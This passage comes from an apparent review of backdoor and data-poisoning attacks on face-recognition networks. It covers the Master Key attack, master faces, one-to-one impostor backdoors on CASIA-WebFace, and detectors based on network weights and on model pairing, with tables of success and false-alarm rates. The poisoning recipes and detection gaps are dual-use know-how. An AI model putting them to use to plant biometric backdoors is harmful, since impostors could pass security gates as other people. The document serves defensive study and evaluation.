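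The correction also needs inputs that are hard to obtain. It relies on a classifier trained on verified clean data, which Wahida and colleagues assume the defender does not have, and it needs the true name of the person in the photograph. After a poison-label attack, the photograph carries the target's name instead, so the correction would pull the image towards the wrong person. Wahida and colleagues propose running the same steps on faces at the gate, where the system does not yet know the true name. If it used the name the visitor claimed, it would help an impostor match his victim.

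Detection alone could still be useful, since people can review the images that the models flag, but the workload depends on the number of false alarms. At the rates measured on LFW and PubFig, screening the 494,414 images of CASIA-WebFace would wrongly flag about 6,000 to 27,000 of them. Reviewers would have to search the flagged images for the 57 photographs that Chen's attacker needed, which the models might not have flagged at all.

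## A face that matches everyone: the Master Key experiment on LFW

Each backdoor in the previous section makes the network output a single name, which the attacker has to choose before training. In their Master Key attack, Guo and colleagues instead trained a verification network to accept the attacker as any enrolled person he claims to be, including people who enrol after the attack. The trigger is the attacker's own face, so he needs no sticker or unusual glasses that a guard might notice. Because he is a live person, an anti-spoofing check should also let him through.

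In the system they attacked, a visitor claims an identity by entering an identifier such as a PIN, and a camera takes a new picture of him. The backdoor therefore has to respond to every new photograph of the attacker, whatever the lighting or pose. The backdoor in Chen's one-photograph attack only had to respond to near-copies of a stored file.

### An attacker who trains the network himself

The Master Key attacker is much more powerful than Chen's corrupt data collector because he trains the network himself. This can happen when a company cannot train a network and pays a service to do it. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, call this full control. The attacker chooses the data, the labels and the loss, and the customer can only test the finished network.

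The attack targets a Siamese network. Each of its two branches converts a 160-by-160-pixel photograph into a vector of 1,792 numbers, and two decision layers classify the pair using the absolute differences between the vectors.

Guo and colleagues froze feature-extracting branches taken from an existing face-recognition program, so only the decision layers learned from the poisoned data. Discarding those layers and comparing the extracted features by cosine similarity would remove the backdoor, as with Chen's frozen VGG-Face. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) instead places the backdoor in the feature extractor.

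The decision layers receive only the differences between the attacker's features and someone else's. Some of his features are probably far from average, so subtracting almost anyone else's leaves a similar pattern, which the layers can learn to treat as a match. Guo and colleagues did not investigate this explanation. Since the order of the two photographs makes no difference, the backdoor should also let anyone pass as the attacker if he enrolled.

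For each pair of photographs *X* and *Y*, training lowers the loss

$$\ell=-t\log f(X,Y)-(1-t)\log\bigl(1-f(X,Y)\bigr)$$

Here *f* is the network's probability of a match, and the label *t* is 1 for "same person" and 0 for "different people". Suppose the network gives a 0.01 probability that the attacker and a stranger match. With the correct label, the loss is 0.01, so the network has little to correct. With the poisoned label, the loss is 4.6, more than 450 times as large. A small share of poisoned pairs can therefore have a large effect early in training.

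### Two hundred thousand pairs from ten photographs

The training photographs came from VGGFace2. Guo and colleagues removed 564 people who also appear in the test collections, which left 2,904,084 images of 8,077 people. Each training batch contained eight photographs of each of 64 people. These photographs formed 1,792 same-person pairs, to which the researchers added 1,792 random pairs of different people. The network went through the data once, in 5,611 batches, for a total of about 20.1 million pairs.

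To poison the data, the researchers picked 1%, 2% or 3% of the pairs at random, replaced one photograph in each with a picture of the attacker, and labelled the pair "same person". They ran the experiment once with each of the paper's three authors as the attacker. Each attacker supplied ten photographs for training.

At a poison ratio of 0.01, about 201,000 pairs contain the attacker. Each of his ten photographs appears in about 20,000 of them, while an ordinary photograph appears in about 14 pairs. If the ratio were calculated from images instead of pairs, it would be 10 in 2.9 million, or 0.0003%, about 3,000 times smaller.

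An attacker who could only add photographs to the collection could not achieve this with ten pictures. If he filed them under his own name, they would appear in about 140 pairs, all correctly labelled. To produce 201,000 false "same person" pairs, he would have to file about 29,000 copies under other people's names, or 1% of all images. Those copies would also appear in a similar number of pairs labelled "different people", which would teach the network the opposite. Guo and colleagues did not test this kind of attack, so we can infer little from their ratio of 0.01 about how much poisoned data an outsider would need.

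### Success against 5,749 enrolled people

The clean network classified 94.51% of the 6,000 LFW test pairs correctly. The nine poisoned networks scored between 93.14% and 94.36%. The largest drop, 1.37 percentage points, amounts to about 80 extra mistakes. All three networks that used the third author's face lost more than one point, so poisoning may have slightly reduced accuracy. A customer without a clean copy for comparison could not detect this.

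Even without poison, 94.51% is a poor score, since Yi and colleagues' 2014 network reached 97.73% on the same test. A careful customer might reject the Master Key network for its ordinary errors alone.

To measure the attack success rate (ASR), Guo and colleagues took three new photographs of each attacker, with different cameras, lighting, backgrounds and poses from those used in training. They compared each new photograph with one picture of every person in LFW. The ASR is the share of these 5,749 people whom the attacker could impersonate. Each range in the table covers the results from one attacker's three photographs.

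| Attacker and number of attempts | Clean network | Poison ratio 0.01 | Poison ratio 0.02 | Poison ratio 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First author, one attempt | 1.10–1.28% | 65.38–77.33% | 90.29–97.33% | 91.75–98.23% |
| First author, three attempts | 1.62% | 83.8% | 98.69% | 99.14% |
| Second author, one attempt | 0.55–1.15% | 68.86–70.67% | 81.79–86.82% | 93.12–97.48% |
| Second author, three attempts | 1.52% | 84% | 94.73% | 98.93% |
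| Third author, one attempt | 1.44–1.78% | 56.14–79.3% | 83.03–96.68% | 85.11–98.17% |
| Third author, three attempts | 2.68% | 86.23% | 98.37% | 99.07% |

The clean network received exactly the same photographs, so it provides the baseline that the Powell and Bush experiment lacked. With the clean network, the attackers passed as someone else in 0.55% to 1.78% of single attempts. At a ratio of 0.01, the backdoor raised this rate by 54 to 78 percentage points.

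The third author's lowest rates come from a photograph taken from the side. Most of his training photographs were frontal, and Guo and colleagues expect more varied ones to help. Even so, the side view matched 56% of the people in LFW at a ratio of 0.01 and 85% at 0.03.

A higher cut-off might reduce these rates. In *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*, Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022) cite guidelines from Frontex, the European border agency, that recommend a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1% or lower. With the cut-off at 0.5, the clean network accepted the three attackers at 5 to 18 times that rate. Guo and colleagues report no success rates for a higher cut-off, so we don't know how often the backdoor would let an attacker through a gate that met the guidelines.

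### Why three attempts gain so little

Many systems allow a few retries. Guo and colleagues assumed a limit of three and counted the attack as successful if at least one of the attacker's three photographs matched:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_3=1-\frac{1}{5749}\sum_{E} r_1(E)\,r_2(E)\,r_3(E)$$

The sum runs over all enrolled people *E*, and *r*<sub>j</sub>(*E*) is 1 if the network rejects photograph *j* as a match for that person and 0 if it accepts it. The product is 1 only for someone whom the attacker fails to impersonate with any of the three photographs.

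At a ratio of 0.01, the first author's photographs succeeded 65.38%, 77.33% and 75.56% of the time. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

$$1-(0.3462\times0.2267\times0.2444)\approx 0.98$$

The measured rate is only 83.8%. If the three photographs worked independently, there would be about 110 people he could not impersonate, but in the experiment there were about 930. Using all three photographs raises the success rate by 6.5 percentage points over the best one alone.

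The reason is that the attempts tend to fail against the same people. Suppose 80% of enrolled people are easy targets, for whom each attempt works 90% of the time, and the other 20% are hard targets, for whom it works 10% of the time. A single attempt then succeeds against 74% of people. Three attempts succeed against nearly all the easy targets but only 27% of the hard ones, or about 85% of people overall. The inputs to this example are invented, but the resulting rates are close to the measured ones. How easy a real person is to target presumably depends on how their features differ from the attacker's, which changes little from one photograph of the attacker to the next.

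A limit of three attempts per account would therefore do little to stop this attacker. Once the system has rejected him for one account, he has a better chance if he claims to be someone else than if he tries the same account again. To catch him, the operator would have to notice that the same face keeps appearing under different names.

### The same backdoor on video frames

Guo and colleagues also tested the third author's networks on the middle frame of each video in YouTube Faces, a collection of 3,425 videos of 1,595 people. These people all appear in LFW too, so the test covers new pictures of some of the same people.

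| YouTube Faces | Clean network | Poison ratio 0.01 | Poison ratio 0.02 | Poison ratio 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary pairs | 85.9% | 85.92% | 85.66% | 85.71% |
| ASR, one attempt | 2.56–3.21% | 67.82–83.43% | 90.21–98.01% | 91.45–98.93% |
| ASR, three attempts | 4.43% | 90.26% | 99.2% | 99.46% |

The attack succeeded more often than on LFW, but so did impersonation without a backdoor. The clean network accepted the attacker about twice as often as it had on LFW, and it misjudged one in seven ordinary pairs. Guo and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to training on still photographs and testing on video frames. The success rates may be higher partly because the network too readily matches different people in video frames.

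### Master faces without poisoning

In a system that compares embeddings by cosine similarity, a master face works only if its embedding is close to those of many people.

In *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution* (2021), Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf looked for such faces in unpoisoned networks. They used StyleGAN, a program that generates realistic faces, and an evolutionary search that kept the faces matching the most people. Fewer than ten faces matched over 40% of the people in LFW on each of three recognition systems. In a follow-up, *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022), which combined photographs with three-dimensional face data, nine faces covered 56% of LFW.

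Terhörst and colleagues tested the published images from Shmelkin's team and a similar project on six newer networks, including ArcFace. With the threshold set for an FMR of 0.1%, a master face matched on average between 0.01% and 0.31% of the people in a collection, about as many as an ordinary stranger's photograph would match. On LFW the figure was never above 0.07%, although both earlier projects had used LFW images to create their master faces. Terhörst and colleagues conclude that the faces exploit weaknesses of the particular network they were optimised for. They did not repeat the search on the newer networks, so their results do not rule out master faces made for those networks.

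They also calculated what share of people a master face could match if a network separated people perfectly. Embeddings of length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere, and two of them match if their distance is at most *r*. On a circle, a point can match at most two people who do not match each other, one on either side. With more dimensions, a point can match more such people, but the total number who fit on the sphere grows much faster.

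Terhörst and colleagues solved this problem by computer for 3 to 10 dimensions and fitted formulas to the results. For 512 dimensions and an FMR of 0.1%, the formulas give room for about 10<sup>106</sup> distinct people, of whom one master face could match about 4 million, though the researchers warn that such extrapolations indicate only the rough magnitude. A master face could therefore match only a negligible share of people spread evenly over the sphere. But 4 million is far more than the number of people in LFW, so geometry alone does not protect a system if an attacker has manipulated its training to gather people around one point.

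### Poisoning a network that uses the cosine

Le Roux and colleagues tried to create master faces by poisoning five designs of feature extractor, all of which use large-margin losses. The triggers were a small patch, a faint wave or, on one design, a mask pattern. The attack succeeded in a comparison if a face with the trigger matched a different person's face without it.

The first version added the trigger to 5% of the training images and randomly shuffled the names on those images, so that the network would associate the trigger with everyone. The network did learn the trigger, since two different people who both wore it matched each other in 95.5% to 100% of comparisons. But people wearing the trigger hardly ever matched anyone without it. The shuffled labels pull triggered faces towards thousands of centres, and apparently the network places these faces in one location that is close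 to none of those centres.

In the second version, the names stayed correct, but the attacker also changed the loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{face}}+\frac{\lambda}{nm}\sum_{i,j}\bigl\lVert e_i^{\text{clean}}-e_j^{\text{trigger}}\bigr\rVert_2$$

The first term is the usual loss, which pushes different people's embeddings apart. The second is the average distance between *n* clean and *m* triggered embeddings, multiplied by a weight λ. Lowering this distance should bring the triggered faces closer to everyone, but the two terms conflict because embeddings that are far apart cannot all be very near the same point.

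| | Master Key, Siamese network | Shuffled names, cosine | Changed loss, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | The whole training process | Some images and their names | Some images and the loss |
| Poison ratio | 1–3% of pairs | 5% of images | 30% of images |
| Part that learns the backdoor | Decision layers | Feature extractor | Feature extractor |
| Trigger | The attacker's face | Patch, mask or wave | Patch, mask or wave |
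| Highest ASR on LFW, one attempt | 98.23% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Highest ASR on any test set, one attempt | 98.93% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

The 15.2% comes from GhostFaceNetV2, the weakest of the five designs, on the frontal-and-profile pairs of CFP-FP. That poisoned network also misclassified 7.4% of the ordinary CFP-FP pairs, and Le Roux and colleagues do not report how often a clean network matched triggered faces to strangers. Some of the 15.2% may therefore be ordinary false matches. None of the other four designs exceeded 6.3% on any test set.

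Another GhostFaceNetV2 network, poisoned with the patch and shuffled names, failed to train properly. On IJB-B, it rejected 99.1% of same-person pairs at a false match rate of 0.1%, which makes it useless for a gate. It still scored 98.9% on LFW, the same as the version trained on clean data.

The difference in architecture probably explains most of the gap between the Master Key and these attacks. Learned decision layers can accept the attacker as both Anna and Ben while still telling Anna and Ben apart, without moving anyone's embedding. Cosine similarity applies the same rule to every face, so the poison has to change where the extractor places faces, which the large-margin loss makes harder. Control over training also matters, but it was not enough in the second version, where the attacker could change the loss and poison far more of the data.

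The experiments also use different triggers, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the architecture. A patch or a wave looks the same on every face, while the Master Key trigger is the attacker's own face, which the frozen branches already distinguish from others. Guo and colleagues left attacks on other architectures to future work. A direct test would use one attacker's face as the trigger on a large-margin extractor and give the attacker the same control over training.

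## Backdoored networks trained on CASIA-WebFace and how they are detected

A one-to-one backdoor is less ambitious than a master face because it only has to make one chosen impostor match one chosen victim. Researchers at the Idiap institute in Martigny, Switzerland, trained hundreds of networks on poisoned copies of CASIA-WebFace to create such backdoors, and designed two methods for detecting them. Unnervik (2024) carried out the largest set of attacks for a doctoral thesis, *Performing And Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms*, training 240 poisoned networks, each with a different pairing of impostor and victim.

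### One person under two names

Unnervik divided the photographs and poisoned the training set as Unnervik and Marcel had in 2022. He added copies of the impostor's training photographs, with a trigger added and labelled with the victim's name, and left the originals under the impostor's name. He then used the ArcFace loss to train FaceNet, a network with about 24 million weights that produces embeddings of 512 numbers.

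In an all-to-one attack, the network can ignore the face, because the poisoned photographs share only the trigger. In a one-to-one attack, every poisoned photograph shows the impostor, whose face the network is also learning to recognise under his real name. The network must therefore map the same face to one embedding without the trigger and to a distant one with it. Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2024) argue in *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* that a small trigger makes this harder still, because a change to a few pixels has to move the embedding a long way.

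In one successful attack, Bruce Lee is the impostor and the actor Rowan Atkinson is the victim. Without the trigger, the distance between Lee's embedding and Atkinson's is 1.32. With the trigger, a checkerboard on Lee's face, it falls to 0.19, which counts as a match at a threshold of 0.25. The distance between Lee's embeddings with and without the checkerboard is 0.87, so the network no longer recognises him as Lee.

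The argument that one-to-one backdoors are harder to learn is plausible, but the Idiap researchers trained no all-to-one backdoors for comparison. They also did not check that their backdoors work only for the impostor, since their tests included nobody else wearing the trigger. The training set has no correctly labelled images of other people wearing the trigger, so the networks had no examples from which to learn to ignore it on other faces. Some may therefore have learned an all-to-one backdoor by accident.

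### A poison ratio of 0.01%

The average person in CASIA-WebFace has 47 photographs, or 0.01% of the dataset. About 33 of these, or 70%, are in the training set of roughly 346,000 photographs. Adding 33 poisoned copies therefore gives a poison ratio of about 0.01% across the training set. If the victim also has 33 training photographs, half of the images under the victim's name are poisoned.

Unnervik and colleagues used each poisoned photograph in training only as often as each clean one, so repetition did not raise the poisoned photographs' effective share. Training usually took 100 passes through the data, and up to 500 for the hardest backdoors.

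They did change how much each photograph counts. They divided its weight in the loss by the number of photographs under the same name, so that every name has the same total weight. If the victim's name has *n*<sub>I</sub> poisoned photographs and *n*<sub>V</sub> genuine ones, the poison's share of the total weight is

$$\frac{1}{10\,575}\times\frac{n_I}{n_I+n_V}$$

With equal numbers, this is 0.0047%, about half the poison's share of the images.

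The second fraction, the poison's share of the weight under the victim's name, probably matters more. If the impostor has 344 training photographs and the victim has 33, the poison makes up 91% of that weight, and the network may no longer recognize the victim's real face. If the numbers are reversed, the poison makes up only 9%, and the network may not respond to the trigger.

This could help explain why Unnervik found that backdoors worked best when the impostor or victim had around 100 photographs, and less well when either had very few or several hundred. He suspects that a mismatch in numbers causes the failures when there are several hundred. When there are very few, he thinks the network has too little material to tell the person from everyone else.

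In their 2022 experiments, Unnervik and Marcel gave the impostor's and victim's photographs extra weight in the loss, but they do not say how much. The ratio of 0.01% therefore understates the poison's influence in those networks by an unknown factor. Someone who could only add photographs to a public dataset could not set these weights, so the attack as tested also requires some control over training.

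### Success by trigger, position and person

Unnervik counted an attack as successful only if the network scored at least 80% on each of four measures: accuracy on everyone's clean photographs, attack success rate (ASR), accuracy on the impostor without the trigger, and accuracy on the victim. The last two matter because a network that misidentifies every photograph of one person out of 10,575 loses only about 0.01 percentage points of overall accuracy.

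By this standard, 94 of the 240 attacks (39%) succeeded. This figure is the share of backdoored networks that were usable, not an ASR. Most of the failed networks either had a low ASR or no longer recognised the impostor or victim properly.

All 240 attacks used a checkerboard on the cheek. Unnervik and colleagues compared this trigger with a small white square around a black pixel at the centre of the face. The table gives the average over the networks they trained and the typical spread between them.

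| Measure | Large checkerboard on the cheek | Small square at the centre of the face |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean photographs | 84.4% ± 1.1 | 84.4% ± 2.2 |
| ASR | 98.7% ± 4.5 | 39.4% ± 43.2 |
| Accuracy on the impostor without the trigger | 92.5% ± 6.8 | 90.8% ± 9.0 |
| Accuracy on the victim | 89.0% ± 4.8 | 83.5% ± 15.2 |

An unpoisoned FaceNet reached about 86%, so the backdoor lowered clean accuracy by less than two percentage points. The impostor and victim appear in far too few test photographs to account for that drop, so it must come mostly from errors on other people.

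The average ASR of 39.4% for the small square is misleading, because probably few networks scored near it. If each network had learned the backdoor either perfectly or not at all, the same average would give a standard deviation of 49 points, close to the measured 43. An attacker who trains the network himself can discard the failures and keep one that works, but an attacker who can only contribute photographs to someone else's dataset can't retrain the network if the backdoor fails.

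The table does not show the effect of position, because the two triggers differ in both size and position. The researchers put the square at the centre because training worked better there. Unnervik and Marcel varied the position in 11 networks but did not report an ASR for each.

The checkerboard results are also hard to reconcile with the 240 attacks. Given the averages and spreads in the table, nearly all the networks should pass the 80% test, but only 39% of the 240 did. The choice of people may explain part of the gap. For the table, the researchers drew impostors and victims at random from the whole dataset, but the 240 attacks used every pairing of 16 selected people, some of whom had far more photographs than average.

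Attack success varied greatly among those 16 people. One of 15 attacks succeeded with the actor Jonathan Tucker as the impostor, and none succeeded with him as the victim. Attacks against each of Regina King, Tia Carrere and Brandy Norwood succeeded in 11 of 15 cases. Attacks between two women succeeded in 32 of 56 cases, compared with 13 of 56 between two men. Attacks between two Black people succeeded in 11 of 12 cases.

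These differences are weak evidence about gender or ethnicity in general. Unnervik assigned both by eye, and each ethnic group contained only four people. The four Black people had between 134 and 492 photographs each, and he thinks these large numbers contributed to the high success rate. In pairings among these four, the poison made up between 21% and 79% of the victim's weight, so neither side was negligible.

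In a smaller test of triggers, the attack succeeded in all seven networks with a picture of a flower tattoo, three of five with the checkerboard, one of five with the small square and none of three with a pasted eyebrow. Unnervik suggests that a network can detect the flower with filters it already uses for faces, but needs a new filter for the checkerboard. With so few networks, the difference between the flower and the checkerboard could easily be due to chance.

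### Looking for unusual weights

A company that downloads a trained network has its weights but may not have the poisoned photographs. The 2022 detector compares these weights with those of networks trained on clean data. Unnervik and Marcel trained 30 clean and 22 backdoored networks, all starting from the same pretrained FaceNet, and retrained only the last few layers.

They examined the layer that turns 1,792 intermediate values into the 512 numbers of the embedding. Its weights form a grid, which they treated as 1,792 lists of 512 weights, one list for each incoming value. They collected the lists from 18 clean networks and shortened each to 76 numbers with principal component analysis, a method that keeps the directions in which the lists vary most. They then described where the shortened lists lie with a Gaussian mixture, a sum of many bell-shaped clusters. The score of a suspect network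 is

$$S=\sum_j\log\sum_i\omega_i\,\mathcal N(x_j;\mu_i,\Sigma_i)$$

Here *x*<sub>j</sub> is one of the suspect network's shortened lists, and each cluster *i* has a weight ω<sub>i</sub>, a centre μ<sub>i</sub> and a shape Σ<sub>i</sub>. A list raises the score if it is near a well-filled cluster and lowers it if it is far from every cluster. A network with a low total score is suspicious. The researchers repeated the procedure with the grid divided the other way, into 512 lists of 1,792 weights.

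The test used the remaining 12 clean networks and all 22 backdoored ones. Every clean network scored higher than every backdoored one, however the researchers divided the grid, which gives an area under the curve (AUC) of 1.0. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen clean network scores higher than a randomly chosen backdoored one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

A perfect AUC means that some threshold separates the backdoored networks from the clean ones in the test, but a threshold fixed in advance could still miss backdoors or raise false alarms. Unnervik and Marcel did not fix one, because they had too few networks to set a threshold and then test it on others. Twelve clean networks are also too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. A detector that wrongly flags one clean network in five would still flag none of the 12 about 7% of the time.

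The common starting point may have made detection easier. The best mixture for the 1,792 lists had exactly 1,792 clusters, which suggests that each list stayed near its own starting position in every network. The detector may then have measured small departures from known positions. If another company trained a clean network from scratch, its weights would be in different positions and the detector might flag it. The extra weight on the impostor and victim in the loss could also have left traces. Testing clean networks trained with extra weight on two random people would have shown whether the detector responds to the backdoor or to this change in the loss.

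### A harder test of the weight detector

In his thesis, Unnervik tested the detector again under more realistic conditions. He used the ArcFace loss and also retrained the last convolution layer, just before the embedding layer. This time he had 193 clean networks, 135 to fit the mixtures and 58 for testing. Only 18 of the 60 poisoned networks had a backdoor good enough to include.

| Weights examined | AUC |
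|---|---|
| Last convolution layer | 0.78 |
| Embedding layer, divided each way | 0.55 and 0.57 |
| Classifying layer, divided each way | 0.63 and 0.45 |

Detection from the embedding layer, which had been perfect in 2022, was now barely better than guessing. Unnervik thinks the backdoor's effects spread through the network when training can change more layers. The loss function also changed, so the test does not show which change made the detector fail. For one of the two divisions of the classifying layer, he could not fit as many clusters as the data seemed to need because the computation was too large.

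This retest was not independent, since Unnervik also helped design the detector, but it is strong evidence against relying on the 2022 result. An attacker has no reason to train only the layers that a detector examines.

Even a detector that worked well would require the defender to have the suspect network's weights and know its design, which rules out services that only return results over the internet. The defender would also need the network's clean training data and enough computing power to train dozens of reference networks. If they download a public dataset that already contains the poison, the reference networks will have the backdoor too, and the suspect network will look normal.

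### Comparing two models

The 2024 method needs neither weights nor training data. Unnervik and colleagues run two face-recognition models on each photograph and check whether their embeddings agree. A backdoor in one model should move that model's embedding towards the victim's, while the other model still recognises the impostor.

Two models cannot be compared directly, because each arranges faces in its own way. The researchers therefore train a translator, which converts an embedding *e*<sub>A</sub> from model A into model B's arrangement:

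$$e'_A=We_A+c$$

The translator has to learn only the grid of numbers *W* and the list *c*. It is trained on photographs from Flickr-Faces-HQ, a collection of about 70,000 faces without names. Each photograph goes through both models, and training adjusts *W* and *c* to increase the cosine similarity between *e*′<sub>A</sub> and model B's embedding. About 13,000 photographs are enough, and training takes seconds on an ordinary graphics card.

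In an invented example, each embedding has two numbers instead of 512, and model B's embeddings are model A's rotated by 90 degrees. The translator converts (*a*, *b*) into (−*b*, *a*). The operator raises an alarm if the cosine similarity is below 0.5.

| Photograph of the impostor | Model A | Model A, translated | Model B | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the trigger | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.50, 0.87) | 0.99 |
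| With the trigger, backdoor only in A | (0.6, −0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.50, 0.87) | 0.12 |
| With the trigger, same backdoor in both | (0.6, −0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.78, 0.63) | 1.00 |

In the second row, the two models disagree, which triggers the alarm. In the third row, both models identify the impostor as the victim, so the attack goes undetected.

The actual tests paired backdoored FaceNets with clean FaceNets, with each other, and with a pretrained network from InsightFace, a face-recognition project. The researchers used only FaceNets that had passed the 80% test, 23 with the large checkerboard and six with the small square. They set the threshold so that 0.1%, 1% or 5% of ordinary Flickr photographs would cause a false alarm. The table gives the share of triggered photographs that caused an alarm at the 1% and 5% settings. Where a cell has two figures, there is one for each direction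 of translation.

| Models in the pair | Large trigger, 1% false alarms | Large trigger, 5% | Small trigger, 1% | Small trigger, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored FaceNet and clean FaceNet | 99.4%, 98.5% | 100%, 100% | 88.9%, 86.8% | 95.8%, 95.6% |
| Backdoored FaceNet and InsightFace | 63.4%, 50.7% | 98.1%, 87.2% | 66.8%, 67.6% | 95.1%, 93.5% |
| Two backdoored FaceNets | 68.8% | 98.0% | 87.8% | 96.4% |
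| Clean FaceNet and InsightFace | 4.2%, 2.0% | 31.1%, 26.9% | 1.7%, 0% | 29.2%, 13.3% |

The last row is the baseline, where no backdoor is present and every alarm is false. At the 5% setting, the clean pair flagged up to 31% of triggered photographs, so some of the high detection rates at this setting may not be due to a backdoor. The trigger covers part of the face, which could make two clean models disagree. The difference in datasets could also cause false alarms, since the triggered photographs came from CASIA-WebFace and the threshold was set on photographs from Flickr. The researchers do not report how often untriggered CASIA-WebFace photographs caused an alarm.

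The 1% setting separates backdoored and clean pairs more convincingly, but pairs with InsightFace missed between a third and a half of the triggered photographs. At 0.1%, these pairs caught only 9% to 24%. If photographs taken at a gate behaved like the Flickr photographs, 10,000 honest travellers a day would cause about 10 false alarms at 0.1%, 100 at 1% and 500 at 5%.

Some of the backdoors were weak, so a missed alarm does not always mean that the impostor gets through. If the embedding of a triggered photograph stays close to the impostor's usual embedding, the photograph causes no alarm but does not match the victim either. Unnervik and colleagues expect the method to work best against the most effective backdoors, which move the embedding furthest. To test this, they would need to count the photographs that both match the victim and avoid the alarm, but they do not report this number.

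An operator with two models could also enrol everyone in both and accept a visitor only if both find a match. This rule needs no translator, and a clean second model would usually reject the impostor. The rule would also reject more legitimate users, because a failed match in either model is enough to refuse them. The researchers did not compare their method with this simpler rule.

### When both models are compromised

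The method can work even when both models in the pair are backdoored. Comparing two backdoored FaceNets revealed the backdoors in 69% to 88% of triggered photographs at the 1% setting, because neither model responded to the other's trigger. The method fails if both models have the same backdoor, as in the third row of the invented example.

Unnervik and colleagues consider it unlikely that both models in a pair would have the same backdoor, because the attacker would have to compromise two suppliers with the same trigger, impostor and victim. But suppliers often train on the same public datasets, so anyone who slipped poisoned photographs into a widely used copy of CASIA-WebFace could give several models the same backdoor. At the 1% setting, pairs of FaceNets trained on CASIA-WebFace caught more attacks than pairs with InsightFace. However, models that share a dataset are also the most likely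 to share a backdoor, so InsightFace is the safer partner because its design and training data are different.

Investigators cannot tell from an alarm alone which model has the backdoor, but they can start from the photograph and the two conflicting identities. A third model could settle the question by agreeing with one of the other two, but the researchers leave this to future work. The absence of alarms is only weak evidence that neither model has a backdoor, because the attacker may not have used it yet. The operator therefore has to keep both models running for as long as the system is in use.

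The detection rates for pairing and the weight detector come from the group that designed both methods. Unnervik's thesis gives the location of the code for both, so other laboratories can repeat the tests with their own models and triggers.

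## Do classifier attacks work on people the model has never seen?

Unnervik tested his CASIA-WebFace networks only on people from the training set, so his success rates may not carry over to a border gate, which has to recognise people the network has never seen. Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*. They planted backdoors in classifiers trained on 5 to 100 people, then used the resulting networks for open-set recognition. They conclude that attacks designed for classifiers work in simple classification but perform poorly in open-set use.

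The experiments used four face-recognition models: FaceNet, ArcFace, MagFace and QMagFace. In MagFace, the length of an embedding reflects the quality of the photograph, and QMagFace also takes that quality into account when it compares two faces. The triggers were a mask, a hat, a red square, digital sunglasses and physical sunglasses. A physical trigger is a real object in the photograph, while software adds a digital one afterwards.

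The two test datasets were LFW and one labelled only "WebFace" in the result tables. That name could mean CASIA-WebFace or the much larger WebFace260M, so the WebFace figures below should not count as evidence about CASIA-WebFace in particular.

### One network, tested with and without a hat

Voth and colleagues report a false non-match rate (FNMR) at several false match rates (FMRs), once for clean photographs and once for photographs with the trigger. These are the LFW results for an ArcFace network trained on 100 people with a hat as the trigger:

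| Test photographs | FNMR when FMR is 0.01% | FMR 0.1% | FMR 1% | FMR 10% | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 57.4% | 41.0% | 19.7% | 5.2% | 98.3% |
| With the hat | 49.0% | 26.4% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 99.8% |

A high FNMR on clean photographs is bad for the operator. If the threshold were set so that one stranger in 1,000 passes, this network would turn away 410 of every 1,000 rightful users.

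A match on a triggered photograph means that the network has linked the trigger to the target identity, so a high FNMR is bad for the attacker. The attack success rate (ASR) is 100% minus the FNMR. At an FMR of 0.1%, the ASR is 73.6%, which means this backdoor works better than the network's ordinary face recognition.

Voth and colleagues consider it unlikely that anyone would use such a system, because it performs so much worse than the original model. In earlier work, the ArcFace network that Deng and colleagues trained on unpoisoned CASIA-WebFace data made only about 28 mistakes on the 6,000 standard LFW pairs, so its FMR and FNMR were both below 1% at the same threshold. The network with the hat backdoor has an FNMR of 19.7% at an FMR of 1%, so a customer who ran even a basic test would reject it.

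The AUC, in the last column, makes the network look much better. Here it is the chance that a pair that should match scores higher than a pair that should not. The clean AUC is 98.3%, but it averages over every possible threshold, including many that no gate would use. At an FMR of 10%, the same network rejects only 5.2% of rightful users, and it would be right 92.4% of the time on equal numbers of same-person and different-person pairs.

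Two cautions apply to the strict columns. In the standard LFW test, 0.01% of the different-person pairs is less than one pair, so the first column means little unless Voth and colleagues formed many more pairs. The tables also give the FMR for each kind of photograph but not the threshold. A real gate has one threshold, which the operator sets using ordinary faces. If the researchers set a separate threshold for triggered photographs, the success rate at a gate could be higher or lower than 73.6%.

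### How the number of people changes the result

A network trained to distinguish only five people can do so using very little information, such as hair colour and jaw shape. Its training does not require it to encode anything else, so it gives many strangers similar representations.

In a simplified model, training draws every face, including a stranger's, to the centre of whichever known person it most resembles, and strangers spread evenly over those centres. Two random strangers then land on the same centre 20% of the time with five centres, 1% with 100, and about 0.01% with the 10,575 people of CASIA-WebFace. To reach a false match rate of 0.1% with either of the first two networks, an operator would need a threshold strict enough to separate faces around a single centre, which would also separate many photographs of the same person.

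The ArcFace results show the same trend, although real embeddings are less crude than that. The table gives the FNMR at an FMR of 0.1% for networks with the hat backdoor.

| People in training | LFW, clean | LFW, with hat | WebFace, clean | WebFace, with hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97.9% | 72.8% | 96.5% | 71.4% |
| 10 | 86.5% | 47.9% | 89.6% | 31.7% |
| 25 | 66.7% | 10.2% | 80.2% | 32.3% |
| 50 | 44.5% | 17.4% | 65.2% | 26.0% |
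| 75 | 39.6% | 14.2% | 57.4% | 26.2% |
| 100 | 41.0% | 26.4% | 52.3% | 27.0% |

When trained on only five people, the network is close to useless for everyone, including the attacker. Training on more people makes it much better at recognising people it has never seen. On LFW the improvement stops at about 75 people, but on WebFace the error is still falling at 100.

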